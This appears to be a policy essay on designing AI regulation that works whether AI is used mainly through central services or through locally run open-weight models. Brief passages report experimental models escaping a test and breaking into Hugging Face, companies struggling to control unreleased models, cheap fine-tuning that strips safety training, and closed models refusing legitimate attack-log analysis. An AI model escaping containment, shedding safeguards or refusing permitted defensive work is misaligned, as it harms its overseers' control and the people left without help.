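# Designing institutions that remain acceptable under two incompatible AI deployment equilibria

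## Two ways AI could reach its users

An AI model can reach its users in two main ways. The company that made it can keep it on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download, run and alter. Both happen today. Nobody knows which will account for most serious use in ten years, and this matters to governments because rules and public spending that suit one arrangement may do little under the other.

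In a central-service future, a few providers control most of the capable AI and can monitor their customers and cut them off. A government can then do much of its AI regulation by licensing and monitoring those providers (a provider regime). In a local-model future, capable downloadable models run widely on hardware that no model provider controls. No provider can monitor these users or cut them off, so a government has to limit the damage to likely targets, for instance by helping hospitals and utilities patch their software faster (a resilience regime).

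Regulators can't wait to see which future arrives before acting, because agencies take years to staff, laws take years to pass, and decisions come up in the meantime. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) recounts that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Legislators made that choice without knowing which future they were in.

### Weights, and who holds them

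A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes these as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training a model means finding good values for its weights, which takes an enormous amount of computing. But the result is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, so it matters a lot who has them.

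With access through an application programming interface (API), only the provider has a copy of the model's weights. The customer's software sends a request to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The provider can log the request, refuse it, change the model overnight or close the account. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are available only this way, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*.

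An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download, run and modify. "Open source", as Lambert uses the term, also requires the training data and code. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. For a regulator, however, the weights matter most, because they are what people need to use and repurpose a model.

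Developers also can't recall model weights after publishing them. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data, and they sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licences don't help much. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

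Running a model locally means running it on hardware the user controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a company's own servers. The questions and answers then don't have to leave that hardware.

### Public weights and local use are separate matters

Whether a model's weights are public and where it runs are separate questions, and all four combinations exist. But people often talk as if "open" meant "on my laptop" and "closed" meant "in the cloud".

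| | Runs in a data centre | Runs on the user's own device |
|---|---|---|
| **Private weights** | Claude and GPT, through an API | Gemini Nano, on some Android phones |
| **Public weights** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 12B, on a laptop |

Claude and Gemma are the two easy cases. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, and its 12-billion-parameter version came out in June 2026. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that this version targets ordinary laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Once the model is on the laptop, Google has no part in how it is used.

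Gemini Nano is a mixed case. Google builds this small model into some Android phones, where it can work without a connection, but does not offer the weights for people to download and modify. Google can replace the model through a software update, but it does not see each request the way it would if the model ran on its own servers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the awkward case for policy. Moonshot first sold it through its own apps and API in October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It kept this promise, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may now download the model, but very few people can run it.

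Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. Compressed to four bits each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes, close to ninety times the memory of the laptop that Gemma needs. K3.1 Pro descends from Kimi K3, a model of the same size, for which Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A smaller set-up may be possible, since the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as a compatible machine. A well-funded company could buy that sort of hardware, but a household could not.

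So most people who use a very large open-weight model will use it as a service, and an industry sells it to them. Fireworks, a company that hosts models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with half that volume on OpenAI's API at the end of March. The two figures come from different months, and the comparison leaves out OpenAI's own apps. Still, one company's servers handle a lot of open-weight use.

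An open-weight model run by a hosting company has features of both a central service and a local model. The host can log requests and close accounts, just as OpenAI can. But the developer has no say in these decisions, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can take the same weights to another host or a rented machine. Power over use has moved from the company that made the model to whoever runs it, and there may be many such operators in many countries.

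Smaller models are easier to run once downloaded, but their quality is somewhat lower. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip twenty-three points below. How fast those gaps close will help decide which of the two futures occurs.

### "Big Compute" and "Proliferation"

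*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, described the regulator's difficulty two years before most of these models existed. It argued that the usual proposals for governing AI rest on assumptions it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. Under this paradigm, more computing power ("compute") produces better models, so the best models come from a handful of companies with huge, conspicuous data centres, and those companies have strong commercial reasons to keep the weights to themselves.

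This world is easier to regulate because there are few companies to watch. The compute used to train a model gives an early hint of its capabilities, so a rule can take effect before release. Chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, so officials can count them and, if necessary, withhold them.

Against this Kembery set a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which dangerous capabilities spread to places where regulators can't easily see them. Five pathways lead there, and their initials spell SHADOW:

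- **Small models** reach a given capability with much less compute. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 13 months.
- **Hidden models** escape official notice. They may fall below a reporting threshold, or come from a developer who reports badly, or sit in another jurisdiction.
- **Augmented models** gain abilities after training, through clever prompting, fine-tuning or merging with other models. One estimate put such gains at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, for under 1 percent of the cost.
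- **Decentralized processes** spread training or use across scattered machines. This was marginal in 2024: the marketplace Akash offered 85 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, when a mid-tier AI company might own 5,400.
- **Open-weight models** let people skip the expense of training altogether.

Over five years, the middle value of that first estimate implies that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 140, and the ends of the interval imply factors of roughly 25 and 2,500. If the factor is 25, a model that only a giant company can train today will still be a serious corporate project in five years, whereas at 2,500 it may be within reach of a small firm. These figures assume that the trend continues, which Kembery did not take for granted.

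The contrast describes well what regulators stand to lose, but it is weaker as a forecast because the five pathways need not occur together. Kimi K3's weights are public, for example, but the model is far from small and runs on the kind of hardware assumed under Big Compute. A regulator who considers only the public weights will conclude prematurely that control through data centres is no longer possible.

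### What the regulator is trying to build

Five terms need fixing before the problem can be put exactly.

A deployment equilibrium is a pattern of AI use that persists because no developer or user gains by departing from it alone. The same technology could support two such equilibria. In an invented example, a firm pays 100 a year for a central AI service. Running a model itself would cost 140 a year when few other firms do so, because engineers and support are scarce, but 80 when nearly all of them do. If everyone uses the central service, a firm that leaves alone pays 140 instead of 100, so it stays. If everyone runs models locally, a firm that goes back pays 100 instead of 80, so it stays local. Which pattern lasts depends partly on where people start.

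Developers face a similar calculation. Kembery wrote that in a world of expensive closed models, giving away a leading model's weights, design and data would be "financial suicide". But where rivals already publish good models for free, a developer that charges for access has to explain what customers are paying for.

An institution is a lasting set of rules together with the organisation that applies them, such as an agency with a statute, a budget and trained staff. Institutions are meant to outlive the people who set them up, but this durability also makes a badly aimed one hard to get rid of.

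An acceptable policy meets a stated minimum standard in each future considered, though it may not be the best in any of them. People will argue over where to set that minimum, but meeting it is less demanding than finding the ideal policy for a future that nobody can identify yet.

Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of events, the probabilities or the values at stake. An insurer that covers house fires faces ordinary uncertainty, because it has long records from a fairly stable world. Nobody has records of past transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate the odds of a local-model future. The parties also disagree about values. Some are more afraid of a few companies holding most of the power than of misuse by thousands of strangers, and better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement.

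The two futures are called incompatible because of what each requires of a regulator, not because the two kinds of technology can't exist side by side. The claim has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, money and staff used for one regime are unavailable for the other. In the strong form, a measure that works in one future does harm in the other, as a strict licensing rule might if it drove users from monitored services to unmonitored copies. Neither form is obviously true of every measure, so each measure needs to be checked separately.

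### Coexistence, and models that never come out

A fair objection is that the world has not settled on either of these. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, brought people from AI companies, universities and civil society to Bellagio, Italy, to discuss open models. Eighteen of them signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), which concluded that open and closed models would "inevitably co-exist in a hybrid ecosystem" and that the useful debate was about where to draw lines in particular cases.

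So far, the evidence fits the prediction. In the developer survey Mozilla published in 2026, 50 percent of respondents used both open and closed models, 29 percent used only open ones and 21 percent used only closed ones. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and a count of developers does not show how much work each kind of model does or where it runs. Companies also offer both kinds. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and gives away Gemma, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes as built from the same technology.

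Coexistence can also last. Suppose half of the invented firms are hospitals, for which keeping records in-house is worth an extra 60 a year (again an illustrative number), and running models locally costs 110 when half of all firms do it. The hospitals stay local because their net cost is 50, well under the 100 they would pay for the central service. The other firms stay with the central service because running models locally would cost them the full 110. No firm gains by switching, so the mixture is itself a deployment equilibrium.

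This weakens the two-future picture as a forecast of market shares, though less so as an account of where the models capable of serious harm end up. Hospitals can summarise records on local machines without causing concern. But a model that can plan a major cyberattack could do serious harm on hardware that nobody monitors, even if most customers still use a central service. An evenly split market could therefore leave a regulator with nearly all of the misuse problem from one future and much of the concentrated corporate power from the other. Bateman and colleagues allowed for this. They thought some future models might warrant more restrictive release, and they noted that a closed model loses much of its supposed safety advantage if its provider doesn't monitor its use.

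The other challenge, which is newer and harder to accommodate, is that the strongest models may not reach the public at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside and around the two companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to control them in tests. Some of the sources also wanted training to stop.

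Partial cases already exist. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best released model, which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is limited evidence, because Anthropic also said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. OpenAI took a middle course with its Astra model, planning to release it broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

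An internal-only future would resemble the central-service future in that a few companies would hold the weights. But a regulator whose powers begin when a model goes on sale would have nothing to act on, and outsiders would have little chance to find faults. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Nor would it stop less capable open-weight models from spreading. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, but calculated that lag from the scores of models that outsiders can test. The lag behind the companies' internal models is longer, and outsiders cannot measure it.

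## What pushes AI towards central services or local models

Whether AI moves towards central services or local models will depend partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, the cost of computing, the value of privacy, and the plans of a few companies. Governments can change nearly all of these, sometimes unintentionally.

### Training costs and the decision to publish

The cost of training favours central services, because the few companies that can afford to train a leading model usually want to charge for it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

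One well-funded developer that keeps openly releasing near-frontier models can supply the whole world, even if all its rivals stay closed. So the local-model future depends heavily on the changing plans of a few companies.

In July 2024 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, Epoch AI noted, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, and then apparently decided to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu had done the opposite, publishing weights after its Chinese rival DeepSeek did. Alibaba had long published open-weight models, but in November 2026 it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

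Revenue explains much of this wavering. Once a model's weights are public, any hosting company can sell it without having paid to train it, and the developer's own service has to compete with them. Open models put pressure on closed developers too. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will ruin closed developers' profit margins, though they think the danger is smaller than it looks. Low prices attract users to open weights but leave less money for training the next model.

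Amazon can give a model away more easily because it earns money from renting out servers. Raschka dates the release of the weights of its Ergo model to 1 December 2026. If most open-weight models came from cloud companies, they would be free to download, but most of the computing might still happen in a few firms' data centres.

### Ord's argument about computing per answer

Besides the one-off expense of training, a model needs computing for every answer it gives, which is known as inference. Developers have found that models often do better when they work for longer on each question. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a shift towards more inference would make open-weight models less important.

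The argument starts from a trade-off. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more training, and offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times more training. If the developer pays for the extra training, everyone who downloads the model benefits for free, whereas users must pay for extra inference themselves on every task. Ord concluded that open-weight models that need a hundred times more inference would be much less attractive to users, and less dangerous in the hands of strangers.

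However, Ord compares a model that needs heavy inference with an equally capable one that doesn't. Users mostly choose between open-weight models and closed ones, and closed ones also need the extra inference, which their providers charge for. Heavy inference puts open-weight models at a disadvantage only if the people running them do so less efficiently than closed providers run their own models.

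For hosted models, the evidence from 2026 mostly goes against Ord's prediction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run, at the developers' advertised prices, at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, and Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. But GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the money. A low price per token saves more on tasks that take more tokens, so heavier inference can draw users towards open weights.

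Open models can still do harm despite the cost of running them. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which would deter few criminals.

Ord's argument works better for a personal laptop. A top-end MacBook produced 40 to 60 tokens a second with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). At 50 tokens a second, it would take more than two days to write 10 million tokens, a tenth of AISI's limit. Long jobs like this will tend to move to a data centre, but not necessarily to a closed provider. Ord also pointed out that inference is easier to spread across many sites than training, which might leave more room for smaller companies.

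Developers can also use the extra inference during training. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through thousands of possible moves, then trained its network to predict what the search would recommend, and repeated the cycle. The improved network needed less searching to play equally well. If language models improve in this way, the developer will once again pay for most of the computing, and anyone who downloads the weights will benefit. Ord thought the consequences of this version were much harder to predict.

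### Hardware, privacy and shared tools

Better hardware would favour local use, but recent gains have come mostly from better models. The largest memory available in a MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best open-weight model that fitted in that memory rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index over the same period. Newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a laptop can run a bigger model at a tolerable speed. For example, gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. Enthusiasts have also learned to store each weight in fewer bits, and have fitted the 284 billion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Flash into 81 gigabytes. The index scores are for uncompressed models, so the compressed copies that run on laptops are a little worse than the scores suggest.

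Hardware costs still favour hosts for the largest models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a rental price of $7.19 an hour for one NVIDIA B300 chip. If the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 were B300s, they would cost about $460 an hour, or $4 million a year if run non-stop. A host can spread that cost across thousands of customers, but a hospital running the model itself would pay all of it.

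Privacy concerns and fear of dependence push users towards local models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, cites an estimate that three providers handle 88 percent of US companies' production use of language-model APIs. Their customers must accept the providers' prices, outages and refusals. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

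Security can also be a reason to stay with a central service. When Mozilla surveyed developers about the difficulties of using open models, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, almost as many as named computing costs (27 percent). A company that keeps its data in-house avoids having to trust an AI provider but must secure the system itself.

Shared tools currently favour central services. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to missing tools rather than weak models. Closed services come with security certifications and data-handling terms that users of open models have to arrange separately. Larger companies did no better than small ones at getting open models into production, so money alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. More users might solve it, because they create demand for tools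 and a supply of engineers who know them.

### Chip controls and copying

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American policy towards China affects which models everyone else can download. Until recently, Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, aims to stop this. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips.

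Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, or roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also removed an export classification for certain AI model weights, which was part of an earlier regime that the government had already said it would not enforce.

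The new rule's most likely effect is to slow the supply of open-weight models, which helps central services. Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

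A shortage of chips can also encourage local use. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and says it performs as well as models about three or four times larger. Smaller models need less hardware to run. A developer without enough chips to serve many customers also has a reason to publish its weights so that others can serve the model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models became prominent in China after the first American chip controls of October 2022. But ChatGPT appeared a month after those controls, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

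Developers can also make up for scarce chips by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models. Epoch AI guessed that distillation makes training several times more efficient but doesn't fully offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. Distillation also works less well for small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while the models distilled from it scored 72.6 percent at 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent at 1.5 billion.

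Copying of this kind depends on access to the closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences, and one source told The Business Times that this contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. If the leading companies kept their best models for internal use, open-weight developers would also lose the best models to copy from.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from about two to seven months, partly because they measure different things. For example, Epoch AI averages general capability over several months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures only hacking skills.

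| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, same index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
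| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |

Raschka measures the lag from the first day a generally available closed model had scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the table gives two figures.

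The typical lag therefore depends on how often open-weight models come out as well as on how good they are. Suppose Moonshot were the only publisher and each of its models arrived 64 days behind. The average lag would be 64 days plus half the interval between releases, or about five months with a release every six months and about eight months with one a year. The chip rule could lengthen the lag by slowing releases, even if Moonshot's models stayed just as good.

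The developer's nationality matters too. Ergo led the American open-weight models, but its lag was about three months longer than Kimi's, so a hospital or ministry that won't use Chinese models has to wait longer.

Mozilla's figure comes from data collected by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR estimates the length of task each model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is four-fifths of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.74, so when the best closed model can manage twelve-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can manage tasks of about seven hours.

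Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. This is hard to believe, because some of their progress comes from copying closed models and would presumably slow as they ran out of better models to copy.

On cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, but on the long network attack it matched only a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded in April 2026, and after such a jump, a lag of a few months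 can mean a big difference in capability.

There is also no clear trend. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each successive era of AI, but there have been only three eras. AISI's range fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

### The lag on a consumer's own machine

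The best open-weight models in these comparisons generally need a server. The lag for models that fit on consumer hardware is a better indicator of what people can do without a hosting company seeing it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that the real lag might be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks.

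The newest estimate in months comes from *Pocket Power*, an investor's blog post from April 2026 (Tunguz, 2026), which put the lag at three to four months for laptops and 23 months for phones. The phone figure matches the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a phone-sized model that Tunguz judged to be as good.

Mozilla's 23-point gap for a single graphics chip is newer, from September 2026, but it is measured in points rather than months. The laptop scores rose by 14 points between October 2025 and May 2026, or two points a month. At that pace, a 23-point gain would take about a year. This rough calculation mixes two versions of the index and two kinds of machine, so it is only good enough to cast doubt on the estimate of three to four months.

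Agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, may take longer still to reach home computers. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, who promotes local AI, forecast that a single gaming graphics card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from February 2026, so the forecast implies a lag of nearly two years for that kind of work.

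So within about half a year, a dangerous capability may be available to anyone who can pay for server time, but it may take a year or two to reach gaming computers. For much of the time in between, most of its users will access it through a host that could monitor them.

### How regulation can tip the market

When each user's best choice depends on what others do, a modest change in costs can send the whole market in a different direction. A small model with invented payoffs shows how.

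Let x be the share of users who run models locally. Each of them gets a payoff of 3 + 4x, and each user of a central service gets 5 + 4(1 − x). The fixed amounts, 3 and 5, stand for price, quality and convenience, and favour central services. The other terms stand for tools, support and skilled staff, which improve as more people make the same choice. Local use is better when

3 + 4x > 5 + 4(1 − x), so 8x > 6, so x > 0.75.

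If fewer than three-quarters of users run models locally, those users do better by switching to central services, and the market moves that way until everyone has switched. Above that tipping point, the market moves towards everyone running models locally. Both end points are deployment equilibria.

Suppose a government expects central services to dominate and sets up a regime to regulate providers. Complying costs 3 per user of a central service, and providers pass this on to users. The payoff from central use falls to 2 + 4(1 − x), and the tipping point falls to 0.375. In a market where half of users are local, local users got 5 before the regulation and central users got 7, so the market was moving towards central services. After the regulation, central users get only 4, so the market moves towards local use, which has no provider for the new regime to regulate.

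With a compliance cost of c, the tipping point is a local share of (6 − c)/8. Any cost above 2 turns an evenly split market from central services towards local models, while a cost of 1 leaves its direction unchanged. Repeal may not reverse this shift. If the local share has already reached 0.8, it is above the original tipping point of 0.75, so the market keeps moving towards local use after repeal.

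A resilience regime also affects the outcome. If public spending on secure tools for local models were worth 3 to each local user, it would lower the tipping point by the same amount as the compliance cost did. A rule that made local use more expensive by 2 would raise the tipping point to 1, and local use could never win. Regulation can therefore make the future it prepares for more likely, but a costly regime for central providers can help push users towards local models instead.

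Nobody has measured the payoffs in this model, and the result depends on how much users gain from making the same choice as others. If the 4s were 1s, central services would be the better choice at every value of x before the regulation, and there would be no tipping point. The model leaves out the possibility that a licence might attract customers who want an audited service, which would offset some of its cost. It also omits hosted open-weight models, though many users who left a closed provider would probably go to a host before they bought their own hardware. The model counts users, but a regulator may care much more about the few who could do serious harm.

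It also assumes that all users are alike, which rules out stable mixtures like the earlier hospital example. Suppose 40 percent of users value privacy enough to gain an extra 4 from local use. When exactly those users are local, each gets 8.6, compared with 7.4 from a central service, so they stay local. The other 60 percent would get only 4.6 from local use, so they stay with the central service. A compliance cost of 2 doesn't change this mixture, but a cost of 3 cuts the central payoff to 4.4, and the central users start to leave.

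## What a regulator needs in each future, and where the needs conflict

The provider regime and the resilience regime each consist of separate measures. Some of these measures still work in the future they weren't designed for, while others fail completely.

### Regulating through providers

Training-compute thresholds are the simplest way to regulate providers. A developer reports how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model, and the regulator imposes stricter duties above a certain number. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Gomes explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The figure is available before release, so it works as an early warning.

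But modifying a published model takes hardly any computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. Under the EU's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and a change this cheap falls far below that threshold. The attack also worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the API, but there the provider can inspect the training examples and delete the altered model.

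Under developer licensing, the developer has to submit more information, such as test results and safety plans, and wait for permission. The regulator can refuse or allow only a limited release. Once the weights are public, a regulator who discovers a new danger can fine the developer or block its next model but can't withdraw the copies. So licensing an open-weight model is a one-time decision, and the regulator has to make it before seeing how people use the model.

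Cloud companies can also verify who is renting a large number of chips and roughly what for. A regulator can use these records to find an undeclared training run or to cut off a sanctioned company. The checks miss anyone who owns the hardware or rents it in a country without such rules. But they remain more useful than the other provider measures after a model's weights are published, because the largest open-weight models still need a data centre.

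Monitoring API use gives the most detail, because the provider sees the requests themselves and can spot patterns across many accounts. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. Anthropic responded by preventing users from altering the conversation history, among other changes. A provider has no such records to examine when someone runs a model at home.

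The last provider measure is the power to suspend a service, and the US government came close to using it in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The halt lasted two weeks (Kitson, 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*), and then Anthropic got permission for a limited release of Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

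So a government can stop a closed model within days, though in this case it also cut off every legitimate customer. It has no equivalent power over a published model. It can order the hosts on its territory to stop serving the model, but it has to find them all, and the weights remain available elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to deal with misuse. If so, a provider regime that covers only developers loses much of its reach once other companies host those developers' models.

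### Limiting harm when anyone can run the model

Patching software requires information about flaws and people to install the fixes. In July 2026 the maintainers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought that AI tools had probably found them. Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak had been giving security researchers access to advanced models to find such flaws. A government can pay for some of the patching, for example by sending engineers to hospitals that can't keep up.

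Little of the money spent on patching software would be wasted in a central-service future. Criminals exploited unpatched software long before language models existed, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed. But patching doesn't stop a provider from misusing its power or charging too much.

Screening of DNA orders works at a later stage, when companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who is asking. This can stop a would-be attacker regardless of where they got advice. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. In a central-service future, screening would duplicate some of the refusals built into those models, but it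 would also catch people who got past the refusals or never used AI. It would not stop cyberattacks or attacks with weapons that need no ordered DNA.

Liability gives companies that deploy a model a reason to test it. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats commercial software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawsuits also do little to deter anonymous criminals. In a central-service future, a law aimed only at deployers would miss the company best able to fix the model, and a clinic could have to pay for faults in a system it can't inspect.

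Public access to defensive tools means a hospital or a small software project can use models about as strong as an attacker's. Hugging Face's staff had this access when they ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, and Uren reports that they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If most AI comes from a few providers, those providers can supply defenders directly, and a public stock of downloadable tools may see little use. It would still be a useful backup when a closed model refuses to help.

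Support for local computing is the most expensive resilience measure and the easiest to waste. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. A government might therefore subsidise chips or build a public data centre. If its citizens then choose cheaper foreign services, the chips will sit idle and lose value. The government could rent them out, but it would have trouble recovering what it spent on the building and power supply.

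### Which measures actually conflict

Two measures can conflict in three ways. They may compete for the same money or staff. One may become an idle asset, which the government has paid for but has little use for in the future that arrives. Or one may obstruct the other. The first column of the table lists measures from the provider regime, and the second lists measures from the resilience regime.

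| Provider measure | Resilience measure | Conflict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licensing | Software patching | Same budget | Both need security engineers |
| Developer licensing, with government testing | Support for local computing | Same budget | Both need advanced chips |
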